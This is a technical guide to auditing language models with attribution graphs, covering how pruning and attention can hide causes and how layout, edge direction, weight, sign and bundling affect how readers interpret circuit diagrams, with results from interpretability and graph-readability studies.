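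An auditor should compare the scores before and after pruning. If the replacement score is already low in the full graph, the transcoder doesn't capture much of the computation. Loosening the pruning threshold won't recover it, so the auditor needs a better transcoder or another method. If the score drops only after pruning, the threshold is too strict.

Graphs often have high completeness but low replacement. Such a graph may explain fairly well what drove a particular feature, but it is weak evidence about which words in the prompt ultimately led to the answer. An auditor could report that a Texas feature promoted "say Austin", while being more careful about saying where the Texas feature came from.

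There is no accepted passing score for replacement, and a higher score does not always mean a better transcoder. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, the design that reconstructed the model's activity worst had the second-highest replacement score of the four, because its 452 active features per token, compared with 360 for the top-scoring design, gave the influence more routes around the error nodes.

A schematic needs its own scores. Neuronpedia calculates them for a hand-picked set of features by counting only the influence that comes from those features, as *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not score their schematics, which often omit dull but necessary parts, such as features that recognise a maths problem. That is reasonable in a research paper, but the full graph's score should never appear beside a schematic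 as though it applied to both.

### What a clean graph can hide

Pruning evaluates each node separately, so it can remove a cause that is spread across many nodes. Suppose 40 features related to an applicant's ethnicity each have 0.3 per cent of the influence on a loan decision. Together they have 12 per cent, which could be more than any single node in the diagram, but pruning might remove all 40 because each one is below the threshold. The auditor would then see no sign of ethnicity in the graph.

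Chen and colleagues also found features that had little effect individually but a much larger one together with features already selected. When they scored such features higher, 50 features preserved the model's behaviour about as well as 75 chosen by the baseline method. Scoring features by changing each one alone worked well for the first 50, but increasing the number to 200 hardly improved the result, apparently because the transcoder could compensate for the loss of any single feature.

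A model can have more than one route to the same answer. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers disabled important attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer) and other heads compensated. In Llama-2 7B, researchers found several parallel pathways writing the same answer. A pruned graph that shows one sufficient route therefore does not establish that no others exist. If an auditor recommends blocking that route, the behaviour may continue.

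The algorithm also ignores the signs of weights, so a feature that pushes towards the answer on one path and away from it on another can rank highly even if the two effects cancel out. Ameisen and colleagues mention a variant that sets negative weights to zero instead, which would give the Houston feature in the six-node example no influence. A high rank therefore does not mean that a feature helped produce the answer, and the treatment of negative weights partly determines whether the diagram shows features that inhibit the answer.

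The standard graph also leaves out inactive features, although their inactivity may explain the output. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for known people and facts suppress a set of "can't answer" features. When the model invents an answer, an auditor would want to know why the "can't answer" features stayed inactive, but the graph doesn't show them. Ameisen and colleagues found the relevant inactive features by comparing a prompt about a known name, Michael Jordan, with one about an invented name, Michael Batkin. No pruning threshold would have revealed them from the Jordan prompt alone.

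Error nodes can also hide the cause. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model a request for malware with the letters scrambled. The model refused, but they could not trace what had triggered the refusal because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Lindsey and colleagues report that error nodes obscure the important circuits in many other cases. Leaving error nodes out would make a diagram look cleaner, but some features would then appear to have no cause.

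### Causes that act through attention

The standard graph has a larger gap, unrelated to pruning, because it takes attention patterns as given. An attention head compares a query from the current position in the text with a key from each earlier position, then copies information mostly from the positions whose keys match best.

Sometimes the whole explanation for an answer is which position the model attended to. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list of options. It did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step affected only where the model attended.

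A study that Purvi Goel and colleagues at Anthropic published in November 2025 shows why this matters for audits. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 of their two-option multiple-choice questions. When they put a statement before each question suggesting that the user would use the answer to do harm, its accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent.

One possible explanation was that the harmful context changed which answer the model represented as correct. Another was that the model picked out the right answer and reversed it at the last moment. The researchers tested the first with a feature that marks correct answers. It was still more active on the correct option in 93 per cent of cases, so the model generally still represented which answer was right. To test the second, they looked at the heads that normally fetch the correct answer. These heads no longer attended to it reliably, so the problem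 arose before any late reversal.

The researchers traced the interference to a feature that is normally active when the model declines a harmful request and offers an alternative. This feature interacted on the query side of these heads with features for harmful content on the key side, and reduced the attention to the correct answer. The interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs of features. Suppressing this one feature brought accuracy back to 93 per cent. Suppressing it only on the query side of some middle-layer heads had the same effect.

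A standard attribution graph would probably have missed this. Judging by the 1945 example, it would have shown a route from the chosen letter to the output, as if the model had simply made a mistake. Pruning might even have removed the refusal feature. Its main effect was on attention, which no edge represents, so the algorithm could have ranked it low.

The explanation is incomplete. Strengthening the harm feature on the wrong answer raised accuracy to 81 per cent, but suppressing it on the correct answer did not consistently restore accuracy. Some of the interaction came from activity that the features did not capture, and Anthropic presents the study as preliminary. Still, the main intervention is strong evidence that the effect passed through attention. Accuracy near 50 per cent also fits muddled attention better than a policy of always choosing the wrong option, which would have put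 accuracy near zero.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) recover some of the missing information in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. They split each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one on the query side and one on the key side, and calculate how much each head contributed to each edge of the graph. On the question about the war, this showed that the heads attended to a "correct answer" feature. Moving that feature to another option changed the model's answer.

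The extra detail makes the graph harder to read. With 100 active features at each position, one head has 10,000 feature pairs between two positions. The method lists the strongest pairs, but it does not automatically identify what kept a head from attending elsewhere. To make the calculation manageable, Kamath and colleagues also replaced cross-layer transcoders with features at every layer, so effects that pass through MLP layers are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied.

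Outside auditors can already try a related approach on a small model, Qwen3-1.7B. Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (April 2026) that Neuronpedia could generate graphs for this model with separate nodes for attention, using a method from the research group OpenMOSS. Clicking on an attention node shows the pairs of features that made it attend from one position to another.

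In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) do not use a transcoder. They trace which earlier parts of the model caused each attention head to attend where it did. On sentences that require choosing between two names, their graphs of Gemma-2 2B averaged 87 nodes and 215 edges, down from 688 and 7,086 with an earlier version of the method. This is close to a readable size. However, the nodes are whole components such as attention heads, and only 31 per cent of the signals between them had a description that passed the researchers' test, compared with 63 per cent for the older and smaller GPT-2.

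Developers can also simplify the model instead of the graph. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) gave GPT-2 additional training so that its heads attended to fewer positions. Explaining 90 per cent of an edge then took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions. This could help developers build models that are easier to audit, but auditors of an existing model would be examining a modified copy.

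### Choosing a threshold and reporting the cut

The sensible threshold is the loosest one that still gives a graph the auditor can read. No experiment has established a best procedure, but the evidence supports the following one.

1. Write down the question and choose the output to match. The *circuit-tracer* library normally traces the ten likeliest next tokens, or fewer if these cover 95 per cent of the probability. It can also trace the difference between two tokens. To find out why a model preferred Austin to Houston, the difference is the better choice.
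2. Score the full graph before cutting anything. If the replacement score is low, find the largest error nodes and check whether they lie on the route in question.
3. Prune at several thresholds, for example 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and record the nodes, edges and scores each time. If the answer to the question changes between thresholds, report that instead of choosing the graph with the neatest answer.
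4. Search the discarded nodes for anything relevant to the question and add up their influence. This is essential if the auditor wants to say that something was not a cause. Automatic labels make it feasible to search hundreds of features.
5. Suppress the relevant discarded features together in the original model. Testing them one by one could miss both combined effects and spare routes.
6. Check whether the answer depends on where the model attended. A route that merely copies a word or an option letter from the prompt is a warning sign. If no attention-tracing method is available for the model, compare prompts that differ only in the suspected cause. This can show that the cause matters, though not how.

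The diagram should carry a short note that gives its thresholds, its size and scores before and after pruning, any earlier cap on the number of features, and the most important omissions. For the six-node example, the note could read: "We pruned with a node threshold of 0.95 and an edge threshold of 0.98. This cut the nodes from 6 to 5 and the edges from 7 to 5, and lowered the replacement score from 1.00 to 0.88. The largest omission is a Houston feature that inhibited 'say Austin' with weight −3. We did not trace attention patterns."

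## Arranging the nodes

After pruning, someone still has to decide where each node goes on the screen. The same 50 nodes can look like a tangle or a few clear routes depending on where they are placed, and this can change how well people read the graph. Researchers have measured these effects since the 1990s, but mostly on graphs whose nodes could go anywhere, which is usually not true of attribution graphs.

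### What position means in an attribution graph

In the usual interactive view, a node's height shows its layer in the model and its horizontal position shows its token. The prompt runs along the bottom with one column for each token, and the output is at the top of the last column. On the Dallas prompt, a Texas feature that is active on the word "Dallas" sits above that word. The "say Austin" feature sits above "is", the last word, because the model predicts the next token there.

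A feature receives input only from earlier layers, and only from its own token or earlier ones. Every edge therefore rises, either straight up or to the right, so a reader can tell its direction without an arrowhead. A feature's height is also a clue to its role. Ameisen and colleagues found that features for particular words are common in early layers and features that promote particular next words are common in late ones, with more abstract features in between.

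Anyone who wants to test the diagram by intervening on the model also needs to know which layers the features are in. On the acronym prompt, the features for "Analytics" acted mostly through "say" features in layer 13 and later. The researchers intervened by overriding the MLP outputs in a chosen range of layers, so a range that covered all the "say" features would have blocked much of the effect they wanted to measure.

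A node's height is a poor guide to when the model computed something, though. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder is placed at the layer it reads from, but it can write to every later layer. Height also depends on the transcoder's design. For example, a cross-layer transcoder merged the chain of Copenhagen features into the first layer.

Because these positions carry meaning, the software can't move a node to get it out of the way. *GuidelineExplorer* (Guckes, Eisenhardt and colleagues, 2024) describes a way of drawing edges that one team had found made edge direction easier to read. When another team tried it on a graph of journeys, whose nodes had to stay at their places on a map, the edges covered one another so heavily that it stopped working. The map graph was also denser than the ones in the original experiment. Attribution graphs are dense too, and their nodes can't be moved freely,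 so advice from experiments with free placement needs checking before it is applied to them.

### Crossings and other drawing rules

Most layout software is designed to reduce edge crossings. The classic evidence for doing so comes from Purchase's *Which Aesthetic Has the Greatest Effect on Human Understanding?* (1997), which tested a single graph of 16 nodes and 28 edges, drawn in ten ways. For each of five drawing rules, one drawing followed the rule well and another followed it badly, while the properties covered by the other four rules stayed within a neutral range.

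Fifty-five computer science students answered three questions about each drawing: how long the shortest path was between two highlighted nodes, how many nodes they would have to remove to disconnect the two, and how many edges they would have to remove to do the same. The second question is close to an auditor's question of whether every path from "Dallas" to "Austin" goes through Texas.

| Drawing rule | Errors out of 3 (rule broken → followed) | Seconds for all 3 questions (rule broken → followed) |
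|---|---|---|
| Few edge crossings | 0.80 → 0.29 | 140 → 66 |
| Few bends in the edges | 0.53 → 0.24 | 81 → 67 |
| Symmetry | 0.31 → 0.29 | 68 → 56 |
| Wide angles between edges at a node | 0.38 → 0.36 | 68 → 77 |
| Nodes and edges on a grid | 0.36 → 0.36 | 77 → 71 |

Crossings had by far the largest effect and were the only property that significantly affected both errors and time. Bends significantly affected errors, and symmetry significantly affected time. Angles and the grid had no significant effect.

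The evidence that crossings matter most is weaker than the evidence that they matter. The five properties have no common scale, so crossings may have ranked first partly because the bad drawing had many of them. The study used one graph and one drawing for each condition, so an accidental quirk of a drawing would also count as an effect of the rule. Among the five drawings that followed their rules, crossings did not stand out, which suggests that they matter mainly when there are many.

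An attribution graph certainly has many. A graph of *n* nodes with no crossings can have at most 3*n* − 6 edges, which is 144 edges for 50 nodes. A circuit diagram of 50 nodes and 100 edges is below this limit, so a drawing without crossings may exist. For the earlier example of a pruned graph, with 300 nodes and 20,000 edges, a standard result called the crossing lemma gives a minimum for any possible layout:

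crossings ≥ edges³ ÷ (64 × nodes²) = 20,000³ ÷ (64 × 300²) ≈ 1.4 million

No arrangement of the nodes can rescue a graph like that. It has to lose most of its edges first.

Edge crossings will probably also make attribution graphs harder to read when an auditor has to trace a route, because the auditor must follow one line past others, whatever the nodes stand for. The finding on bends matters only if the software bends edges around obstacles instead of drawing them straight. Symmetry is untested and could mislead an auditor, since two routes drawn as mirror images might look equally strong when one has ten times the weight of the other.

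Later work supports the finding on crossings but not every layout rule. *Exploring the Design Space of Aesthetics with the Repertory Grid Technique* (2020) reviewed the literature and identified 29 proposed rules for drawing graphs, only 13 of which had experimental evidence of an effect on readability. *Investigating Crossing Perception in 3D Graph Visualisation* (2025) found that visible crossings still made graphs harder to read on a stereoscopic 3D display, though less so when the crossing edges were further apart in depth.

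A newer experiment tested a different principle, that nodes a few steps apart in the graph should be close together on the screen. Graph-drawing researchers call departures from this "stress". Mooney, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Stress in Graph Drawings*, asked 36 people to find shortest paths in graphs of 10, 25 and 50 nodes, drawn at nine levels of stress. Accuracy rose steadily as stress fell. The correlation between the two was 0.94 for the smallest graphs and 0.80 for the largest. These correlations are between averages, so they overstate how closely stress and accuracy are related for any one reader or drawing. Low-stress drawings also tended to have fewer crossings, so the experiment could not separate the two effects.

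This finding is also conditional, because an attribution graph has high stress when each node's position is fixed by its layer and token. For example, a word in the prompt may have a direct edge to the output, which makes them neighbours in the graph, but the drawing puts them at opposite ends. Software can reduce this stress only if it is allowed to move nodes regardless of layer and token.

### Following one route

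Purchase's experiment varied the crossings in the whole drawing, while Ware, Purchase and colleagues, in *Cognitive measurements of graph aesthetics* (2002), studied the path people had to find. Response time depended on the path's length, its straightness and the number of edges crossing it, and much less on the total number of crossings in the drawing. This finding probably applies to a small, clean schematic, where the reader can see the route almost at once. It is less reliable for a full attribution graph, given the 2020 result that clutter across the whole drawing matters more than the shape of the path.

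Graphs with a hierarchy are a closer match to attribution graphs, because their edges have a direction and their nodes have levels. In 2002, Korner and Albert measured how quickly people understood such graphs, varying the crossings, the slope of the edges and the number of levels. Huang (2008) reports in *An Eye Tracking Study into the Effects of Graph Layout* that crossings had the largest effect, and that even crossings that didn't involve the nodes in question slowed people down. The task was to reason about the order of items, which resembles asking whether one feature comes before another on the way to the output, so the finding is likely to transfer to attribution graphs, at least for speed.

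*Eye movements reveal distinct search and reasoning processes* (Korner, 2011) reports three later experiments with hierarchical graphs. People first searched for the relevant nodes and then reasoned about how they were connected. The graph's properties mostly did not affect the search. This suggests that in an attribution graph, a search box can find the Texas features for the auditor, but the layout will still matter once they are found. This has not been tested with interactive graphs.

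Edge crossings slow readers more when the edges cross at small angles. Huang recorded the eye movements of 16 people as they looked for paths in a graph of 32 nodes and 43 edges. The path looked the same in three drawings, and only the edges crossing it changed. People took a median of 6.8 seconds when nothing crossed the path, 14.7 seconds when edges crossed it at nearly right angles, and 29.4 seconds when they crossed it at small angles. Nobody gave a wrong answer. At the small-angle crossings, people's eyes went back and forth as they worked out which line to follow.

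That drawing also had more crossings than the others, so angle alone may not explain the delay. Huang, Eades and Hong isolated the effect of angle in *Larger crossing angles make graphs easier to read* (2014). In a controlled study, 22 people judged the length of a path that parallel lines crossed at various angles, and did better when the angles were larger. In another study, 37 people searched for shortest paths in real-world graphs. Of four measures of crossing angle, the smallest angle on the path best predicted how well they did, so one very sharp crossing may be enough to make a path hard to follow.

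The effect of angle is likely to transfer to circuit diagrams because it depends on how the eye follows a line. Improving the angles is harder because the software cannot rotate an edge when the node positions are fixed.

### Where readers look first

Huang also found that people tend to follow edges that head towards the target node, a habit he called the geometric-path tendency. In one drawing, the shortest path ran far from the straight line between the two nodes. Fifteen of the 16 people began with a longer path nearer that line, and three gave a wrong answer. One participant reported often finding the shortest path last.

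The tendency does not explain every error. In another of Huang's drawings, the correct path lay close to the direct line, yet almost a third of the answers were wrong, apparently because people spent most of their time in a crowded area elsewhere. Mooney and colleagues note that in the 2020 experiment, a path's deviation from the direct line affected difficulty less than several measures of crossings did. Huang had expected the tendency to predict performance more reliably than crossings do.

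This habit could still mislead an auditor. If "Dallas" has a direct edge to the output, the auditor would follow that edge before finding the route through Texas, and might conclude that the model had skipped the intermediate step even if the direct edge was weak. Whether this happens depends on the labels. Those in Huang's graphs were only arbitrary identifiers, whereas a node marked "Texas" may attract attention wherever it is.

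Position also affects what people overlook. Pohl, Schmitt and Diehl (2009), in *Comparing the Readability of Graph Layouts using Eyetracking and Task-oriented Analysis*, tracked the eye movements of 36 students and found that they seldom looked at nodes near the border of a drawing. When Huang's participants had to find the node with the most connections, they started in dense areas and then jumped around with no apparent system. An auditor who searched a circuit diagram this way could miss a node and wrongly conclude that a cause is absent.

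### How layered layout works

Layered layout, also called hierarchical layout, is the standard way to draw a graph whose edges all run in one general direction. Sugiyama and colleagues published the best-known version in 1981. The method suits a simplified Dallas circuit with seven nodes: the words "capital", "state" and "Dallas", the features Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin", and the output "Austin". The circuit's main route runs from "Dallas" through Texas and "say Austin" to the output. Both "capital" and "state" feed "say a capital", which feeds "say Austin". A direct edge also connects "Dallas" to the output.

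1. **Assign each node to a row.** A simple rule puts every node one row above the highest of its sources. The three words go in row 0, Texas and "say a capital" in row 1, "say Austin" in row 2 and the output in row 3.
2. **Break up the long edges.** The direct edge from "Dallas" to the output skips two rows, so the software adds an invisible placeholder, called a dummy node, in each of them. Every edge now joins neighbouring rows.
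3. **Order the nodes within each row.** A common method places each node at the average position of its sources. The words are in positions 1, 2 and 3. The sources of "say a capital" average 1.5, while Texas has its only source at 3, so "say a capital" goes to the left of Texas. The opposite order would have created two crossings. The software sweeps up and down the rows until the crossings stop decreasing. It may not find the best order, because minimising crossings is a hard computational problem.
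4. **Set the exact coordinates.** Keeping the order, the software spaces out the nodes and lines them up so that important edges run straight. Here it can put the whole main route in one column.

A large attribution graph can need too many dummy nodes to handle easily. If the graph has one row for each of the model's 18 layers and its edges are spread evenly over the pairs of layers, the average edge needs more than five dummy nodes. A graph with 20,000 edges would then need over 100,000, which is another reason to prune the graph before laying it out.

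Hierarchical layout is popular for graphs that resemble small attribution graphs. Isaacs and Gamblin (2019), in *Preserving Command Line Workflow for a Package Management System*, studied dependency graphs of software packages, most of which had fewer than 50 nodes. They surveyed 224 open-source projects that draw dependencies of some kind, and 58 per cent used a hierarchical layout. The people they interviewed already thought of dependencies as a hierarchy, and could tell from the vertical order which package depended on which.

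Layered layout is popular, but in one experiment people read it much less accurately than two alternatives. Pohl and colleagues drew random graphs of 10, 15 and 20 nodes in three ways and asked people to name the nodes along a path between two given nodes. Participants answered correctly 58 per cent of the time with layered layout, 93 per cent with force-directed layout, and 91 per cent with orthogonal layout, whose edges run only horizontally and vertically. Eye tracking showed that they dwelt on crossings in the layered drawings but hardly did so in the orthogonal ones. This fits Huang's finding that right-angled crossings slow people down less than crossings at sharp angles.

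| Task | Layered | Force-directed | Orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a path between two nodes | 58% | 93% | 91% |
| Find four nodes that are all connected to one another | 29% | 76% | 31% |
| Find the node with the most connections | 75% | between 75% and 78% | 78% |

The path result probably understates how well people can follow paths in layered attribution graphs, because it came from random graphs, which have no natural direction for the rows to show. Pohl and colleagues expected layered layout to work better for following flows through a graph with a clear hierarchy. Bae and Watson's participants usually succeeded on much larger layered graphs, although the software helped them.

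The weakness at finding tightly connected groups is more worrying. Features with the same role can be in different layers and on different tokens, so fixed positions may scatter a group that the auditor needs to see together.

### Two layouts of the Dallas circuit

The seven-node circuit shows how much fixed positions can hurt readability. The table gives each node's place in two layouts. The fixed layout keeps the token columns and model layers, though the layers are invented for this example. The freed layout uses the rows and columns from the four steps above.

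| Node | Fixed layout (token, layer) | Freed layout (column, row) |
|---|---|---|
| "capital" | 2, 0 | 1, 0 |
| "state" | 5, 0 | 2, 0 |
| "Dallas" | 7, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Texas | 7, 6 | 3, 1 |
| "say a capital" | 8, 10 | 2, 1 |
| "say Austin" | 8, 15 | 3, 2 |
| Output "Austin" | 8, 18 | 3, 3 |

All the edges in the fixed layout are straight lines. In the freed layout, a straight edge from "Dallas" to the output would lie on top of the main route, so the edge goes around it through column 4. Hidden overlaps like this can make a drawing much harder to read. Mooney and colleagues found one set of drawings unusually hard, partly because edges on the shortest path lay directly on top of other edges.

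| | Fixed layout | Freed layout |
|---|---|---|
| Crossings in the whole drawing | 5 | 0 |
| Crossings on the main route | 3 | 0 |
| Changes of direction on the main route | 2 | 0 |
| Bends within an edge | 0 | 2 |

In the fixed layout, the edges from "capital" and "state" to "say a capital" both cross the edge from Texas to "say Austin", and the direct edge from "Dallas" to the output crosses all three. So every crossing on the main route falls on the one edge that shows Texas leading to Austin. That edge also meets the direct edge at a very sharp angle, less than 20 degrees however wide the columns are.

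The token columns cause all five crossings. "Say a capital" sits above the last word, to the right of "Dallas", while its sources are to the left, so their edges have to cross the main route. Moving the features to other layers would still leave five crossings, as long as the edges are straight and go upwards. If the software keeps the layers but uses the columns of the freed layout, all five disappear.

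That suggests a compromise in which height still shows the layer and each label gives the token, for example "Texas (on 'Dallas')". This would keep the information needed to plan an intervention. The compromise is untested, and larger graphs will rarely be as clean as this one.

### Choosing a layout for the question

The two layouts serve different questions. No experiment has compared them with auditors, so these choices rest on the evidence from other graphs.

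| Auditor's question | Layout | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs mattered? | Fixed | The prompt stays in reading order, and each word can have its influence score beside it |
| Is there an intermediate step? | Freed | The route through Texas is straight and nothing crosses it |
| Do two routes compete? | Freed | Each route can have its own side of the drawing |
| Is an expected cause absent? | Fixed | The auditor can check one column at a time |
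| Do two prompts use the same mechanism? | Fixed | Corresponding features appear in corresponding places |

The fixed layout works best for comparing two prompts when they have the same number of tokens. If "Chicago" replaces "Dallas", an auditor can look for an Illinois feature where the Texas feature was. Software that laid out each graph separately might put the two features on opposite sides. Designers of graphs that change over time also often fix node positions so that readers can keep a stable mental picture, as Guckes and colleagues describe.

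The freed layout can also mislead, because someone has to choose which path to straighten. A straight path down the middle of the page looks like the explanation, and rival paths end up near the edges, where Pohl and colleagues found that people seldom look. The auditor should set a rule for the choice before seeing the drawing, such as straightening the strongest path, as calculated during pruning. The auditor should also straighten any rival path that is almost as strong.

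Readers may also see meaning in positions that have none. In the freed layout, "say a capital" is above the word "state", but the model computed it at the last word. Ameisen and colleagues warn in one of their schematics that node positions don't correspond to tokens unless stated. A freed diagram for an audit needs the same warning and a link to the fixed version, so that the auditor can check each feature's actual position.

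## Drawing the connections

Every edge in an attribution graph has a direction, a weight and a sign, which designers usually show with arrowheads, line width and colour. In a dense graph, these additions can make the drawing harder to read than plain lines would.

### Direction

Arrowheads usually sit at the target end of the line, so they overlap when many edges arrive at one node. In 2009, Danny Holten and Jarke van Wijk compared arrows with lines that taper from wide at the source to narrow at the target, lines that curve clockwise, and lines that fade from dark to light, from light to dark, or from green to red. Tapered lines clearly did best on speed and accuracy, according to the summary in *An Extended Evaluation of the Readability of Tapered, Animated, and Textured Directed-Edge Representations* (Holten, Isenberg and colleagues, 2011). Combining tapering with a second cue, such as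 curvature, brought no significant improvement.

In two follow-up experiments, people had to say whether they could get from a green node to an orange one in exactly one step. The first, *Performance Evaluation of Tapered, Curved, and Animated Directed-Edge Representations in Node-Link Graphs* (Holten, Isenberg and colleagues, 2010), tested three designs on 27 people. Participants made errors in 4 per cent of trials with tapered lines, 4 per cent with animated dashes that moved towards the target, and 10 per cent with lines that curved most sharply near the source.

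The second experiment had 25 participants. Tapered lines were again the fastest to read on average, but people were more accurate with animated dashes whose length varied with the length of the edge. The differences were small. In the 2011 experiment, average times for the five designs ranged from 1.3 to 1.6 seconds, and accuracy ranged from 93 to 97 per cent. Answering "no" every time would have scored about 75 per cent.

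The graphs in these experiments were much easier than attribution graphs. Those the 2011 paper calls dense had 280 nodes, but each node had only one or two outgoing edges. The layout software could also move nodes apart to make room for the lines.

Tapering failed in *MobilityGraphs* (von Landesberger, Brodkorb and colleagues, 2016), which drew the movements of Twitter users around London. The data had 606 places, each fixed in position by geography, and 21,727 links, or about 36 per place. Guckes and colleagues attributed this failure, mentioned earlier, to overlapping edges. Another reason, given in the 2016 paper, is that tapering already uses the line's width, which makes an edge's weight difficult to show. The team instead made each line fade from dark to light and shifted it to one side, so that movements in opposite directions stayed apart. They relied on their own judgement as designers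 and did not test the designs on readers.

Attribution graphs share all the conditions that caused trouble in London: fixed positions, many edges per node and weights the reader needs to see.

In *Design principles for origin-destination flow maps*, Jenny, Stephen and colleagues (2016) report a closer test than Holten's. They showed 215 people maps of flows between fixed places, with line width representing quantity. Participants had 30 seconds per map to count the flows of a given size that left or reached one place.

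| Task | Correct with arrowheads | Correct with tapered lines |
|---|---|---|
| Count flows leaving a place (first map) | 51.4% | 42.5% |
| Count flows leaving a place (second map) | 31.1% | 20.2% |
| Count flows reaching a place (third map) | 51.4% | 14.2% |

Jenny and colleagues suggest that a long line narrows too gradually for people to notice, and that a thin line has little width to taper. They also think tapering makes incoming lines especially hard to read. That would be a serious drawback in an audit, because auditors must read a feature's incoming edges to find out what drove it. The third map also had longer and thinner lines than the others, so the incoming flows may not be the only reason for its low score. Arrowheads worked better on every map, but about half or more of the answers were wrong even with them.

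Software can reduce the overlap by sliding arrowheads along their lines. Binucci, Chimani and colleagues (2016), in *Placing Arrows in Directed Graph Drawings*, found that on real-world graphs of up to 100 nodes, the usual placement caused 30 to 50 per cent more overlaps than the best one. They did not generate graphs with more than 2.5 edges per node, because cluttered drawings leave few free places for an arrowhead, and they did not test the results on readers.

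Most attribution graphs don't need arrowheads, because every edge in the fixed layout runs upwards. If the nodes can be moved, the edges can still all run upwards, with a note in the caption to explain this. Line width can then show each edge's weight. A schematic with only a few boxes can also have arrowheads, since they would overlap very little.

### Straight and curved lines

Fixed positions can also hide whole edges. In the fixed layout of the Dallas circuit, "say a capital", "say Austin" and the output are all in the last token's column. If "say a capital" also had a direct edge to the output, a straight line between them would pass behind "say Austin" and look exactly like the two shorter edges that meet there.

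On one of Jenny and colleagues' maps, other lines completely covered two of the straight flows, and nobody who saw it counted the flows correctly. Even when the researchers accepted answers that missed only the hidden flows, 70 per cent of answers were correct with straight lines, compared with 90 per cent when the same flows were curved.

Adjusting each curve by hand to avoid overlaps probably matters more than curvature itself. In an experiment by Xu and colleagues, people read graphs whose edges all had the same curvature more slowly and less accurately than graphs with straight edges. For a circuit diagram, the sensible rule is to keep an edge straight unless it would pass behind a node or lie on top of another edge.

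### Weight

An edge's width could represent at least three different numbers, and someone has to choose one before drawing the weights. The six-node example from the pruning section has these values, where the score is the number the software uses to prune edges.

| Edge | Weight | Share of the target's input | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" → Texas | 4 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Texas → "say Austin" | 12 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
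| "capital" → "say Austin" | 5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| "Dallas" → Houston | 2 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| Houston → "say Austin" | −3 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| "say Austin" → output | 8 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| "Dallas" → output | 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

If width showed the raw weight, the second edge on the Texas route would be three times as thick as the first. The two weights are inputs to different features and have no common scale, so the thicker edge could mislead a reader into thinking that the route gets stronger. If width showed shares instead, the edge from "Dallas" to Houston would be as thick as any in the drawing, although it hardly matters to the answer.

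The score avoids both problems because the scores entering a feature add up to the scores leaving it. For "say Austin", 0.48 + 0.20 + 0.12 = 0.80. The Texas route therefore has the same width at its first two steps and joins the other routes at "say Austin". If the software keeps the original scores after pruning, any mismatch between a feature's incoming and outgoing scores shows how much of its input or output the pruning removed. The score ignores signs, though, and describes influence on the output, so an auditor who wants to know what activated a particular feature should look at the raw weights.

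Most of the support for using line width to show quantity comes from convention. Jenny and colleagues collected flow maps, and 90 per cent of those that showed quantities varied the line width. In their experiment, they grouped the quantities into three or four classes because people can misjudge widths that fall between those in the legend. A circuit diagram could do the same and print the exact values beside the main edges.

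Opacity is a poor way to show an edge's strength. Von Landesberger and colleagues found that making the lines more transparent did not remove the clutter from their London map. Transparent lines also look darker where they overlap, so several weak edges in the same place can look like one strong edge.

### Sign

In an attribution graph, confusing a negative edge with a positive one reverses the explanation. An auditor who missed the minus sign on the Houston edge would think Houston had helped produce "Austin".

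Colour is the obvious way to show an edge's sign. Von Landesberger and colleagues coloured each flow on a scale from blue through white to red to show whether it had decreased or increased between two times. The middle of that scale would disappear on a white page. A circuit diagram needs only two solid colours, one for each sign, because width already shows an edge's strength.

Blue and orange are safer colours for positive and negative connections than green and red, which people with the most common forms of colour blindness find hard to tell apart. The experiments on edges offer little guidance on colour blindness. The 2010 study of tapered lines and a later comparison of diagrams and matrices both tested participants for it, but neither reported how well colour-blind people did.

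The diagram should therefore also show the sign without relying on colour. Negative edges can be dashed, and any printed weights can include a plus or minus sign. In schematics with arrowheads, negative edges can end in a flat bar instead, which biologists use to show that one gene inhibits another. The second cue is for readers who can't use the first, so Holten and van Wijk's finding that a second cue did not help is not a reason to omit it.

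Only the negative edges should be dashed. In the 2011 experiment, participants read lines made of repeated chevrons most slowly and least accurately, and found them visually noisy. A simple check is to print the diagram in black and white and see whether someone can still sort the edges by sign.

### Merging nearby lines

Edge bundling pulls lines that run close together into a shared curve, like wires in a cable. This can make the broad flows in a crowded map much easier to see, but it can also make unconnected nodes look connected.

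Suppose a model refuses a loan application. In its graph, one edge connects a feature for the applicant's name to a feature for the greeting, because the reply addresses the applicant by name. Another connects a feature for low income to a feature for refusal. The two edges run side by side up the page, so bundling software merges them in the middle and separates them near the top.

| From | To | Edge in the graph? | Apparent route in the bundled drawing? |
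|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Greeting | Yes | Yes |
| Low income | Refusal | Yes | Yes |
| Name | Refusal | No | Yes |
| Low income | Greeting | No | Yes |

An auditor who follows the line up from the name cannot tell which branch to take at the fork. If the auditor takes the one to refusal, they may report that the model rejected someone because of their name, when the only evidence is how the software drew two unrelated edges. If *n* edges with no nodes in common share a bundle, each of the *n* sources appears to lead to all *n* targets, which makes *n*² − *n* false connections, or 90 for ten edges.

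*Edge-Path Bundling* (2021) describes a method that prevents this error. It works as follows:

1. Sort the edges from longest to shortest.
2. For each edge, look for the shortest other path between the same two nodes. In a directed graph, the path must follow the directions of its edges.
3. If there is such a path and the detour is short enough, redraw the edge as a curve along the path. The user sets the limit on the detour.
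4. Keep the edges that make up the path where they are, so that they can carry the curve.

In the loan example, no other path leads from the name to the greeting or from low income to refusal, so both edges stay straight and the false connections don't appear. The paper also tests the method on a graph with no structure, made of 1,000 nodes joined into random pairs. Three standard bundling methods produced what looked like meaningful flows, while edge-path bundling left the edges straight.

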